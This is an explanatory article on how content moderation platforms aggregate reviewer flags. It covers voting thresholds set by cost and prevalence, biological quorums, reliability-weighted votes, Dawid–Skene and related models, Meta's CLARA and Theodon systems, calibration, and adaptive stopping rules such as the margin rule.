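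The bottom row might describe a credible threat of violence. The platform would then act on posts with just one flag, although 96% of them are harmless. In a thousand posts, it would catch about nine more threats than majority vote does, but it would also remove 231 more harmless posts, and those removals may fall more heavily on some groups of users. Few platforms would want to delete that many. They could respond to a single flag with something milder, such as hiding the post until a specialist has looked at it, and keep deletion for posts with more flags. A milder action does less harm to an innocent author, which makes such a low threshold reasonable.

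Meta has set a higher threshold for removal where it thought a mistake would do more damage. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a practice dating from 2013, in which staff listed users and organisations for whom they judged a mistaken removal riskier. Posts in this system can go through several levels of review, in rare cases up to the company's leadership, and the final reviewer can leave a post up after an earlier one decided to remove it. Meta's estimate of the damage depends on who posted as well as what they posted, which is harder to defend than a high threshold for a whole category of speech.

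### Team size and the queue

A larger team can change which threshold is best, even if the costs stay the same. With five of the example's reviewers, a post with three flags has a 67% chance of being a violation, so majority vote becomes the best rule when both errors are equally costly. Requiring four flags of five, as a platform might for political speech, makes sense if a wrongful removal is between 2 and 42 times as costly as a miss. This rule catches 53% of violations, and 98% of the posts it removes are violations.

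Filtering posts before reviewers see them also lowers the number of flags needed for removal. If a classifier raises prevalence in the queue to 50%, a two-to-one vote for removal means a 94% chance of a violation. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, majority vote is then the best rule, with 122 mistakes per thousand posts, compared with 149 for one-yes and 329 for unanimity. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the innocent posts that a classifier sends to reviewers tend to look like violations, so reviewers may wrongly flag more than 10% of them.

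Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out exactly when majority vote makes the fewest errors possible, counting both kinds equally. If reviewers err at the same rate on both kinds of post, prevalence must lie between that error rate and one minus it for majority vote to be the best rule. So it is not the best rule for reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time in a queue with 5% violations. Adding more reviewers does not help, because a one-vote margin is equally strong evidence in a team of three and a team of nine. When the two error rates differ, the range depends on team size. For the example's reviewers, it runs from 5.8% to 56% with a team of three and from 2.6% to 36% with a team of five. The 5% queue is only just outside the range for three reviewers, which is why unanimity beat majority vote there by so little.

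A test with AI models as the reviewers suggests how much a well-chosen threshold can reduce losses. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers: checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of statements. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items, used these to choose a threshold for each committee under several assumptions about costs, and measured the losses on the other half. Majority vote had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost and prevalence, while treating the models' errors as independent, cut this by 13% to 52.50. Allowing for errors that the models shared cut it further to 50.77, so most of the gain came from taking costs and prevalence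 into account.

None of these tasks was content moderation, and the conditions were less extreme than in many review queues. Li and Hai combine prevalence and costs into a single number, (1 − *p*)/*p* × *W*/*M*, which is the likelihood ratio the votes must exceed for removal to have the lower expected cost. They tried values from 0.25 to 4, but the value is 19 in the 5% queue with equal costs, so the size of the saving may not carry over. The direction of the effect should still hold, because Li and Hai also prove that for a given committee the best threshold never falls as this number rises.

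### Where the one-yes rule came from

The name "one-yes rule" seems to come from research on finding where a photograph was taken. In *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing*, Kohler, Purviance and Luther (2017) wanted crowd workers to narrow down the area an expert would have to search. Each worker compared a picture of the scene, usually a drawing from above, with 16 squares of satellite imagery, exactly one of which was correct, and answered "yes/maybe" or "no" for each. The researchers tried majority vote, individual averages and different numbers of workers in pilot studies, and groups of three with a one-yes rule worked best. They describe the task as a search for a needle in a haystack, in which missing the right square is much worse than flagging a wrong one.

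In the second of two experiments, each with 540 workers, 98.3% of the groups of three that saw only the drawing flagged the right square, compared with 78.3% of those that saw only a ground-level photograph. The groups with only the drawing also flagged 51% of the wrong squares, so only about one flagged square in nine was correct. This precision is even lower than the 0.16 of the moderation example, but here a false flag took up only a little of an expert's time. The flag counts still helped the expert, because the right square was among those with the most flags between 58% and 86% of the time, depending on the materials, compared with 33% by chance. A moderation platform can copy this design by sending every post with at least one flag to a specialist, who would look first at the posts with the most flags.

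The rule is older than its name. Li and Hai trace it to the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who studied organisations that approve a proposal as soon as one member likes it and called them polyarchies. Luther and others later tried the one-yes rule on political posts in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023).

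### Quorums

Biologists ask a similar question about animals, such as how many members of a shoal must take fright before the whole shoal flees. They call the required share a quorum. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, argue that majority vote is only one possible quorum and often a poor one. For a large group to reduce both kinds of error, the quorum must lie between a single member's false-flag rate, *f*, and recall, *r*. In a big team, the share of reviewers who flag an innocent post settles near *f* and the share who flag a violating post settles near *r*. Any quorum between the two therefore separates the posts, and majority vote works only if one half lies in that range.

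For the coded hateful phrase described earlier, each reviewer flags 40% of the posts that use it and 2% of innocent posts, so a threshold of half lies outside the range between the two rates. A majority of nine such reviewers catches 27% of the violations, fewer than one reviewer alone. A rule of three flags out of nine catches 77% and removes only 0.06% of the innocent posts. So the usual lesson of the jury theorem, that people who are more often wrong than right should not pool their votes, is mistaken when the errors are this lopsided. Marshall and colleagues conclude that pooling independent judgements always helps if the quorum is right. Their condition is about large groups and gives a range rather than a number, so the Bayesian calculation above is more useful for a team of three or five. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) had already derived a general version of that calculation for committees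 of a fixed size in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*.

On one point the biologists' advice appears to contradict the moderation example. They find that rarer dangers and costlier false alarms usually call for a lower quorum, whereas in the example rarer violations call for more flags. The results differ because the members of Marshall's groups adjust their standards to the costs and the prevalence before they vote, while the reviewers in the example flag at fixed rates whatever the queue contains. When false alarms are costly, Marshall's voters say yes only on strong evidence, so each yes is more informative and the group needs fewer of them. In one simulation, where a false alarm cost ten times as much as a miss, members became so reluctant to say yes that majority vote was right only 30% of the time in large groups. A quorum of 3.5%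 brought accuracy close to 100%.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere between the two. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* describes a large body of research showing that individuals lean towards the safer answer when one error costs more than the other, and notes that there is far less research on how groups do this. A platform that tells its reviewers "when in doubt, take it down" and also adopts a one-yes rule counts the harm of a missed violation twice. To set the threshold properly, it should measure its reviewers' flag rates under the instructions they actually work with.

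### When nobody knows the costs

One objection is that the calculation needs numbers that platforms rarely have. For a new rule, a platform may not know how common violations are or how often its reviewers make mistakes. The cost ratio is even harder to set, because it requires weighing the harm to a frightened target against the harm to a silenced author, and people disagree about how to do that.

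Majority vote also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. In the 5% queue, it is the best rule only if a miss is between 1.2 and 24 times as bad. A rough estimate is often enough, because a team of three has only three thresholds to choose from. For example, the one-yes rule is best for anyone who thinks a missed threat is somewhere between 25 and 500 times as bad as a wrongful removal. When the comparison is uncertain, Li and Hai recommend working out the range over which each threshold is best and seeing where the plausible values fall. People who dislike putting numbers on harms can instead say how sure they want to be before a removal, which is an equivalent choice. Requiring a 90% chance of a violation amounts to treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss.

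Platforms can estimate the other numbers by having experts check a sample of posts, as Meta does for its precision figures. Meta has also said it is using AI to help measure how common violations are, but the figures it publishes are shares of views, not of the review queue. Purificato and colleagues found that one can usually tell from estimated error rates whether majority vote is the best rule. For users who want a guarantee, they offer a stricter test that holds with high probability but misses some cases where majority vote is best.

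Measuring costs is harder. In a survey on hate speech, *How do you feel?* (2023), 136 crowd workers rated decisions by an invented social network. Half used a scale of their own, which the researchers then standardised, and half used a fixed 100-point scale. Missed hate speech scored worse than a wrongly flagged post on both, at −28 against −17 on the standardised scales and −62 against −51 on the fixed one. The paper's discussion gives the opposite interpretation, that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. Using either pair of scores as the error costs in the example queue would favour majority vote for a team of three.

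The right comparison, however, is between acting on a post and not acting on it. Participants also gave credit for correct decisions, and on the first scale they valued leaving a harmless post alone (+36) more than catching a hateful one (+18). On that scale, the gap between the right and wrong decision is then 53 points for a harmless post and 46 for a hateful one. On the 100-point scale, the two gaps are almost equal. Both results would favour unanimity. The same answers therefore support different thresholds, depending on how the analyst turns them into costs. The participants were also bystanders, and the author of a deleted post or the target of a hateful one might give very different scores.

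Regulators have begun to expect platforms to weigh the two errors explicitly. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covers software that compares uploads with known intimate images shared without consent. Under the draft, a platform should balance the software's precision against its recall, based on the risk of harm, what it knows about how common such images are, the share of false positives and how well it catches them. It should record its reasoning in writing and review the balance at least every six months. The draft applies to software settings, but a platform could choose and document a voting threshold in the same way.

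Some lawyers object to weighing the two errors against each other. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article published by the British technology-law society SCL, argues that a small number of false positives is enough to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. If that is right, a large benefit to other users does not by itself outweigh a wrongful removal. A platform that accepts this argument can set a minimum precision and then choose the rule with the highest recall that meets it. In the example, a minimum of 90% means a team of three has to be unanimous, which gives a recall of 34%. Requiring four flags out of five would raise recall to 53%, and four out of seven to 87%, if the platform can pay for seven reviews of every post.

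## The case for weighting reviewers by their record

Majority vote and the k-of-n rules count a flag from a careful, experienced reviewer the same as a flag from someone who clicks at random. People who favour weighting think a platform should use what it knows about each reviewer. In the earlier team with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, which is less often than the best reviewer alone.

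### The best weight for each vote

Assume for now that violating and innocent posts are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally harmful, and that each reviewer errs independently of the others and equally often on both kinds of post. Suppose the 90% reviewer flags a post and the two 60% reviewers vote to keep it. If the post is a violation, only the best reviewer was right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is innocent, only the best reviewer was wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. These votes are four times as likely for a violation as for an innocent post, so the post has an 80% chance of being a violation even though two of the three reviewers voted to keep it.

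The same calculation works for any team. A flag from a reviewer with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds of a violation by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote to keep divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the platform can give each reviewer the weight

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

add up the weights on each side, and adopt the heavier side's answer. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, showed that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions.

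| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A reviewer who only guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their vote is informative. In the example, the best reviewer's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two reviewers' combined 0.81, so the rule always follows the best reviewer and is right 90% of the time. It would take six agreeing reviewers with 60% accuracy to outvote one with 90% accuracy.

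In a team of three, any sensible weighting amounts to either following the best reviewer or taking an ordinary majority. The best reviewer should decide alone only if their odds of being right exceed the product of the other two's odds. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and two who are each right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1 each, so the two rules are equally good for that team. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, weighting gives the same decisions as an ordinary majority, which is right 92.8% of the time. Weighting therefore helps a team of three only when its members are very unequal in accuracy.

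Weighting has more room to help in larger teams. With five reviewers whose accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 60%, a majority vote is right 87.1% of the time, the best reviewer alone 90%, and the weighted vote 91.2%. In this team, the weighted vote follows the best reviewer when the second or third reviewer agrees, or when both of the weakest do. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when the weighted rule reduces to a simple majority, or to a majority of the most competent members.

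### One number or two

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a reviewer who misses violations from one who flags too much. Suppose a cautious reviewer flags 70% of violating posts and 2% of innocent ones, while an aggressive reviewer flags 90% and 30%. In a balanced queue their accuracy is similar, at 84% and 80%. But a flag from the cautious reviewer multiplies the odds of a violation by 35 (0.70/0.02), while a flag from the aggressive one multiplies them by 3. In a queue where 5% of posts are violations, a post seen and flagged only by the cautious reviewer has a 65% chance of being a violation, compared with 14% if only the aggressive reviewer has seen and flagged it. A vote to keep a post is stronger evidence that the post is innocent when it comes from the aggressive reviewer.

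It is therefore better to give each reviewer two weights, log(*r*/*f*) for a flag and log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)) for a vote to keep, where *r* and *f* are that reviewer's own flag rates on violating and innocent posts. The platform adds the weights and compares the total with a threshold that depends, as before, on prevalence and on how bad each kind of error is. This method needs two more numbers per reviewer.

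### How agreement reveals accuracy

A platform can measure these rates by giving reviewers posts that experts have already labelled. Expert time is expensive, though, and if a reviewer is right 80% of the time, a test of 50 posts can estimate that rate only to within about 11 percentage points.

A platform can also estimate reviewers' accuracy from their votes alone, because good reviewers agree with each other more often than poor ones do. If the three reviewers in the first example, A, B and C, err independently, A agrees with each of the others on 58% of posts, and B and C agree on 52%. With balanced posts, the agreement *a* between two reviewers satisfies 2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies. Here the left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes A, and 0.04 for B and C. For A, (2*p* − 1)² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives an accuracy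 of 0.9 without anyone knowing the right answer for any post. Purificato and colleagues describe a published method that estimates accuracy in this way, from the agreement within groups of three workers.

The calculation needs a lot of data. B and C agree on 52% of posts, and they would agree on 50% if both were guessing at random. They would have to judge about 2,500 of the same posts before that gap was twice its sampling error. The calculation also assumes that most reviewers are better than chance, because three reviewers who were wrong as often as these are right would agree with each other at the same rates.

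### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model describes each reviewer by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer for each true answer. With two possible answers, the flag rates *r* and *f* determine the whole matrix, because each row adds up to 1. With four possible answers, the matrix requires twelve numbers per reviewer.

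If the platform knew the true labels, it could count each reviewer's errors, and if it knew the error rates, it could work out the likely labels by Bayes' theorem. It knows neither, so the model alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess for each post, usually the share of reviewers who flagged it.
2. In the M-step (for maximisation), treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence and every reviewer's flag rates. A post with a guess of 0.67 counts as two thirds of a violating post and one third of an innocent one.
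3. In the E-step (for expectation), treat those rates as true, and recalculate each post's chance of being a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C each judge the same 20 posts. A flags 11 of them, and B and C flag 7 each. The last three columns give the chance of a violation at each stage.

| Who flagged the post | Posts | Starting guess | After one round | After four rounds |
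|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A and one other | 6 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| A alone | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| B alone or C alone | 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Nobody | 7 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The starting guesses add up to 8.33 violating posts, so the first M-step sets prevalence at 8.33/20, or 42%. The posts that A flagged contribute 7.67 of the 8.33, so A's flag rate on violating posts is 92%. A also flagged 3.33 of the 11.67 innocent posts, or 29%. The same calculation gives B and C each a flag rate of 64% on violating posts and 14% on innocent ones.

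The E-step then applies those rates. If only A flagged a post, the violating case has probability 0.42 × 0.92 × 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.050 and the innocent case 0.58 × 0.29 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.124, so the chance of a violation is 0.050/(0.050 + 0.124), or 29%. A lone flag from B or C now counts for much less, because A voted to keep the post.

A's estimated error rates fall with each round, because A flagged nearly all the posts that now look like violations. By the fourth round, the model estimates that a post flagged by A but not by the other two reviewers is more likely than not a violation. With enough rounds, the model converges on A being right about every post. That may be true, but 20 posts are very weak evidence for it.

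### Difficult posts and careless reviewers

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a reviewer's error rates are the same on a blatant threat and on an ambiguous joke. GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each post its own difficulty instead. As Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, write it, the chance that reviewer *j* judges post *i* correctly is

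σ(θⱼ e^γᵢ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

θⱼ is the reviewer's ability, and e^γᵢ is larger for easier posts. For example, a reviewer with ability 1.5 is right 95% of the time on a post with an easiness of 2, but only 57% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. A reviewer with ability 0.5 is right 73% and 52% of the time on the same posts. Anyone's vote on a very hard post is close to a coin toss.

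The product θⱼ e^γᵢ is also the log-odds weight of the reviewer's vote. Easiness multiplies every reviewer's weight on a post by the same amount, so it cannot change which side is heavier when violations and innocent posts are equally common. It does change how confident the platform should be in the result and how much a mistake should count against a reviewer, since an error on a hard post is weak evidence about ability. One weakness of GLAD for moderation is that it gives each reviewer only one number, so it cannot distinguish a strict reviewer from one who flags posts too readily.

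MACE, a 2013 model of careless workers, assumes that on each item a worker either tries and gives the right answer, or "spams" and answers out of habit. It scores each worker by the probability that they are trying. A worker who spams 40% of the time, and always clicks "no violation" when spamming, flags 60% of violating posts and no innocent ones. Their flags therefore deserve a lot of trust, and their votes to keep a post deserve little.

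All three models estimate each reviewer's reliability from patterns of agreement among reviewers. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that this could bias the estimates against reviewers with valid minority views. A reviewer who recognises a slur that the others do not know would look unskilled or careless, and the model would give their next vote less weight. Models of individual reviewers' standards, which belong to the debate over whose judgements should count, are designed to treat such disagreement as more than error.

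### CLARA

Facebook used a model of this family, CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters; Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), to measure how common violations were, assess reviewers, and reduce the number of reviews. Like the Dawid–Skene model, CLARA estimates prevalence, each reviewer's confusion matrix and each item's true label together. But it is fully Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity rather than one best guess. It repeatedly draws a plausible true label for each item, given the votes and the labels currently assigned to all the other items. Its confidence that an item is a violation is the share of draws in which the item is labeled as one.

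CLARA also uses scores from classifiers, which it treats as "artificial reviewers" that give a number instead of a yes or no. The system estimates how scores are distributed among violating items and among innocent ones. If scores near 0.8, for example, are four times as common among violating items as among innocent ones, then such a score is as strong evidence of a violation as a flag from a human reviewer who is right 80% of the time. Scores cost almost nothing, so they can replace some human votes, at least where the classifier is good.

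Facebook asked for additional reviews only when CLARA's confidence was too low. Nguyen and colleagues report that this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority vote in one production deployment. If majority vote meant three reviews of every post, a 20% saving would be 600 reviews per thousand posts, or six hours of work at 100 reviews an hour. But the figure is a maximum, and it does not separate the benefit of weighting from the benefit of collecting votes only when they are needed. A platform that used plain majority vote and called in a third reviewer only when the first two disagreed would also save reviews. The published curve of accuracy against number of reviews does not separate the two benefits either, because it relies on simulated right answers and mistakes and compares CLARA with assigning the extra reviews at random.

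The paper also reports that CLARA's estimates of violation rates were unbiased and held up when reviewer quality changed. This is harder to reconcile with the 2026 jump in Instagram's measured nudity that followed changes in how reviewers worked, although Meta may have used a different method to measure it. A model that learns from agreement can correct for one reviewer who becomes careless, but if all reviewers adopt a new reading of a rule, it cannot distinguish a change in reviewers from a change in the posts.

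By 2020 the team had identified a problem with assuming constant error rates, which is that reviewers make more mistakes on hard posts. A classifier's score often indicates which posts are hard. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor called Theodon, in which each reviewer's two rates vary smoothly with that score. Meta deployed it mainly to measure the prevalence of violations, which often make up less than 0.1% of content. Meta therefore samples more of the posts that a classifier rates as suspicious, and most items receive three labels or fewer. Unlike GLAD, Theodon does not try to infer difficulty from the votes, since difficulty is hard to estimate from three votes. On public datasets, it improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 1–4% over the best existing methods.

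### Tests on small teams

The simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, mentioned earlier, is one of the clearest tests of weighting on teams of three, five and seven. It has 1,500 yes-or-no items, split evenly between the two answers, and twelve simulated annotators. Five are experts with accuracies between 85% and 97%, five are mediocre, at 58% to 72%, and two are worse than chance, at 35% to 50%. Randomly chosen annotators vote on each item, and three methods try to recover the right answers from the votes. The table gives the average share of items each method labelled correctly over 60 runs, for the original group and two variations on it.

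| Annotators | Votes per item | Majority | Reliability weights | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Nobody worse than chance | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| More misses than false alarms | 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| | 5 | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
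| | 7 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

In the original group, the Dawid–Skene model with three votes did slightly better than majority vote with five. Its advantage was largest when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, because the model estimates the two error rates separately. With coded language, moderators may also miss more than they wrongly flag.

Reliability weights, by contrast, did almost nothing. Each annotator started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 whenever they agreed with the team's decision, and lost 0.1 whenever they disagreed, between a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 2. Anyone who agreed more than half the time drifted up to the ceiling, so the experts and the mediocre annotators both ended with a typical weight of 2. With three votes per item, even the annotators who were worse than chance ended near 1.9, because the team's decision included their own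 vote and was wrong on a fifth of the items. Since the weights were nearly the same, the weighted vote was close to a majority vote. Running the updates over the data up to twenty times made no real difference. A platform had adopted this rule because it wanted a simple, auditable score for each person. The paper concludes that this is a good reason to have the score but does not make it a good way to combine votes.

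The test favours the Dawid–Skene model in two ways. The simulated annotators err independently and at constant rates, as the model assumes. With three votes per item, each of the twelve also gives about 375 answers, which is plenty of data for estimating those rates. Six or seven points is therefore probably near the most a platform could expect from a similar mix of reviewers.

The gains are smaller with real people. In *SQUARE* (2013), Sheshadri and Lease compared methods on seven collections of yes-or-no labels from crowd workers. On average, majority vote was right on 79.2% of items and the Dawid–Skene model on 82.2%. GLAD and another method that gave each worker a single reliability score did worse than majority vote, at 78.7% and 77.2%. On two of the seven collections, no method improved on majority vote. In one of those, the workers were mostly accurate and majority vote was already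 right 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced the votes with simulated ones from workers averaging 65% accuracy, the Dawid–Skene model scored 85% and majority vote 67%. When the workers averaged 55%, both scored 45%, because the votes contained too little information for the model to find the better workers.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) is more favourable to majority vote. It argues that earlier comparisons used poorer workers and fewer labels than real projects, which usually screen their workers and collect five or more labels per item. Under those conditions, majority vote was very competitive and, on average, more accurate than methods based on confusion matrices.

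More recent results are also mixed. Purificato and colleagues tested a collection with three votes per item and positive answers on 12% of items, which resembles a review queue more than most collections do. Majority vote was right on 90.5% of items and the Dawid–Skene model on 94.0%. On a balanced collection with five votes per item, majority vote scored 88.7% and the Dawid–Skene model 50.2%, which is what guessing would achieve. Since the votes were clearly informative, the low score looks more like a failure in fitting the model than a fair measure of it. But a platform without reference labels might not notice such a failure, and majority vote avoids it because it needs no fitting. Models that combine reviewer ability with item difficulty came first, by small margins, on four of the six collections that Wullschleger and colleagues tested. The Dawid–Skene model did well on photographs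 of animal species that look alike, where people tend to confuse the same pairs. It might have a similar advantage with moderators who regularly mistake harassment for hate speech.

### Reviewers with too few labels

Many crowd workers label only a few items, and Sheshadri and Lease warn that complex models then fit noise. Consider 100 workers who are each right 80% of the time and label ten posts each. About eleven of them will get all ten right, and about twelve will get six or fewer right. A platform that set weights directly from these scores would give the first group infinite weight and the second a weight of 0.41 or less, although all 100 are equally accurate.

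Estimating a worker's accuracy separately for violating and innocent posts takes still more data. If 5% of posts are violations, a worker who labels ten posts has a 60% chance of seeing no violations, in which case nobody can estimate how many that worker would miss. Even a worker who sees five violations and normally catches 70% of them has a 17% chance of catching all five and looking perfect.

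The usual remedy is to start from an assumption about reviewers in general and update it with evidence. Theodon, for example, starts from an average of 80% for both of a reviewer's rates. If that assumption counts as much as 20 posts of evidence, a reviewer who then gets ten out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of (16 + 10)/30, or 87%, and a weight of 1.87. A reviewer who gets six out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 73% and a weight of 1.01. Two of the weaker reviewers would outvote the stronger one, so a team of these three would decide by ordinary majority. With little evidence, a sensible weighting scheme gives much the same decisions as majority vote, and the two differ more only as the record grows.

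Weighting therefore suits employed moderators better than occasional jurors. A moderator who reviews 100 posts an hour sees 800 in an eight-hour day, about 40 of them violations if prevalence is 5%. Those posts help estimate the moderator's accuracy only if another reviewer has also judged them or experts have checked them. Many platforms leave most decisions to one reviewer, so they may have to arrange second reviews to estimate accuracy.

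A record can also change how people vote. If a reviewer's weight, or their job, depends on agreeing with colleagues, they have a reason to vote for what they expect the others to choose. A classifier that votes creates a similar risk if the platform trains it on the team's decisions, because its mistakes may then influence the labels it learns from. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* suggests limiting the model's weight and sending a fixed share of items to humans only, but did not test either measure.

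### Whether to believe the percentages

Weighted methods usually give a probability along with the decision, which a platform needs if it wants to remove posts only when it is, say, 90% sure. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the posts rated at 90% are violations. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested the common methods on 39 collections of human labels, some about toxic comments, and found them all badly calibrated.

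Majority vote was underconfident when the share of votes was used as the probability. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time in a balanced queue, the majority's share in a two-to-one vote is 67%, but its answer is right 80% of the time. When violations are rare, the vote share can be overconfident instead. In the 5% queue from earlier, a post flagged by two of three reviewers had only a 46% chance of being a violation.

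The Dawid–Skene model and GLAD were overconfident. Singer and colleagues prove that a weighted vote based on Bayes' theorem is perfectly calibrated if the reviewers' true error rates are known and their errors are independent. But platforms can only estimate the error rates, and when reviewers share a misunderstanding, the model treats their matching votes as independent evidence. If a platform removed posts that an overconfident model rated 90% likely to break the rules, it would remove more innocent posts than it intended. A system like CLARA, which stops asking for reviews once its confidence is high enough, could also stop too early.

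The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, 13.6 for the Dawid–Skene model and 13.7 for GLAD. Singer and colleagues then applied a standard correction, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a stated 99% into 91%. The correction reduced the gap to 5.9 points for the Dawid–Skene model and 6.1 for GLAD, but only to 10.6 for majority vote. The correction doesn't change which label is most likely for each post. To find the right number, a platform needs posts whose correct labels it knows, so a platform that chose the Dawid–Skene model to avoid paying for expert labels would still have to buy some.

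## The case for asking for another vote only when it is needed

A platform that sends every post to five reviewers gets more votes than it needs on a blatant death threat and may get too few on an ambiguous joke. Critics of fixed teams prefer to collect votes one or two at a time and stop when another is unlikely to change the decision. CLARA reduced the number of reviews at Facebook partly by doing this. The approach needs a rule for when to stop and a signal that a post needs more votes.

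### Stopping once the result is certain

The mildest version is to stop asking for votes once the remaining ones cannot change the decision. If the first three of five reviewers agree, for example, the platform need not ask the other two. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) use this method throughout their experiments in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*.

Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time and errs independently, and voting stops once three of up to five reviewers agree. Three votes are enough on 37% of posts, four on another 37%, and the remaining 26% need all five. The average is 3.9 votes per post, and the accuracy is 83.7%, the same as when all five reviewers vote every time.

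Early stopping works with any k-of-n rule, but how many votes it saves depends on the rule and the queue. In the running example's queue, where 5% of posts are violations, majority vote needs 2.2 votes per post with three reviewers and 3.3 with five. A stricter rule of four flags out of five needs only 2.3, about the same as a majority of three, because two votes to keep a post are enough to prevent its removal, and 81% of innocent posts get those from their first two reviewers. The one-yes rule saves much less, since all three reviewers on a team must vote on every post that nobody flags.

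With several labels, the platform can stop collecting votes once only one label can still win. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) applies this test to repeated votes from AI models. The test gives the same winner as the full number of votes and needs no reference labels.

A platform that waits for each vote before requesting the next may leave a threat visible for longer. It can shorten the wait by requesting at once the minimum number of votes needed for a decision (three in a best-of-five) and asking for more only if the reviewers disagree.

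### The margin rule

Best-of-five still allows at most five votes, and it requires at least three even when the first two reviewers agree. The margin rule removes both limits. The platform collects votes until one answer leads by a fixed number, δ. With δ = 2, voting can end at 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on.

*Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2026) models the voting process as a random walk. The walk starts at zero, moves up one step for each correct vote and down one for each incorrect vote, and ends at +δ (a right decision) or −δ (a wrong one). This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until they have won or lost a set amount.

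Let *p* be the chance that a vote is correct and φ = *p*/(1 − *p*) the odds. Take any sequence of votes that ends in a right decision and reverse every vote. The result is a sequence that ends in a wrong decision. The first sequence has δ more correct votes than incorrect ones, so it is φ^δ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the odds of a right decision are φ^δ to 1, and

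accuracy = φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ).

The expected number of votes follows from the walk's average speed. Each vote moves it up by 2*p* − 1 on average, and its average end point is δ × (2 × accuracy − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

expected votes = δ × (φ + 1)/(φ − 1) × (φ^δ − 1)/(φ^δ + 1).

When *p* is 0.7, φ is 7/3, and stopping at a lead of two gives an accuracy of 0.845 with an average of 3.45 votes. This is slightly more accurate than best-of-five with early stopping and uses about 0.45 fewer votes per post. The next table shows the same comparison for other levels of skill.

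| Accuracy of each reviewer | Best of five: accuracy | Best of five: votes | Lead of two: accuracy | Lead of two: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 4.07 | 0.692 | 3.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 3.89 | 0.845 | 3.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 3.63 | 0.941 | 2.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 3.32 | 0.988 | 2.44 |

The same figures show that the margin rule moves votes from easy posts to hard ones. With a required lead of two, if reviewers are right 90% of the time on easy posts and 60% on hard ones, each hard post gets about 1.4 more votes on average. The average number of votes per post never exceeds δ², which is four in this case, even if every reviewer is guessing.

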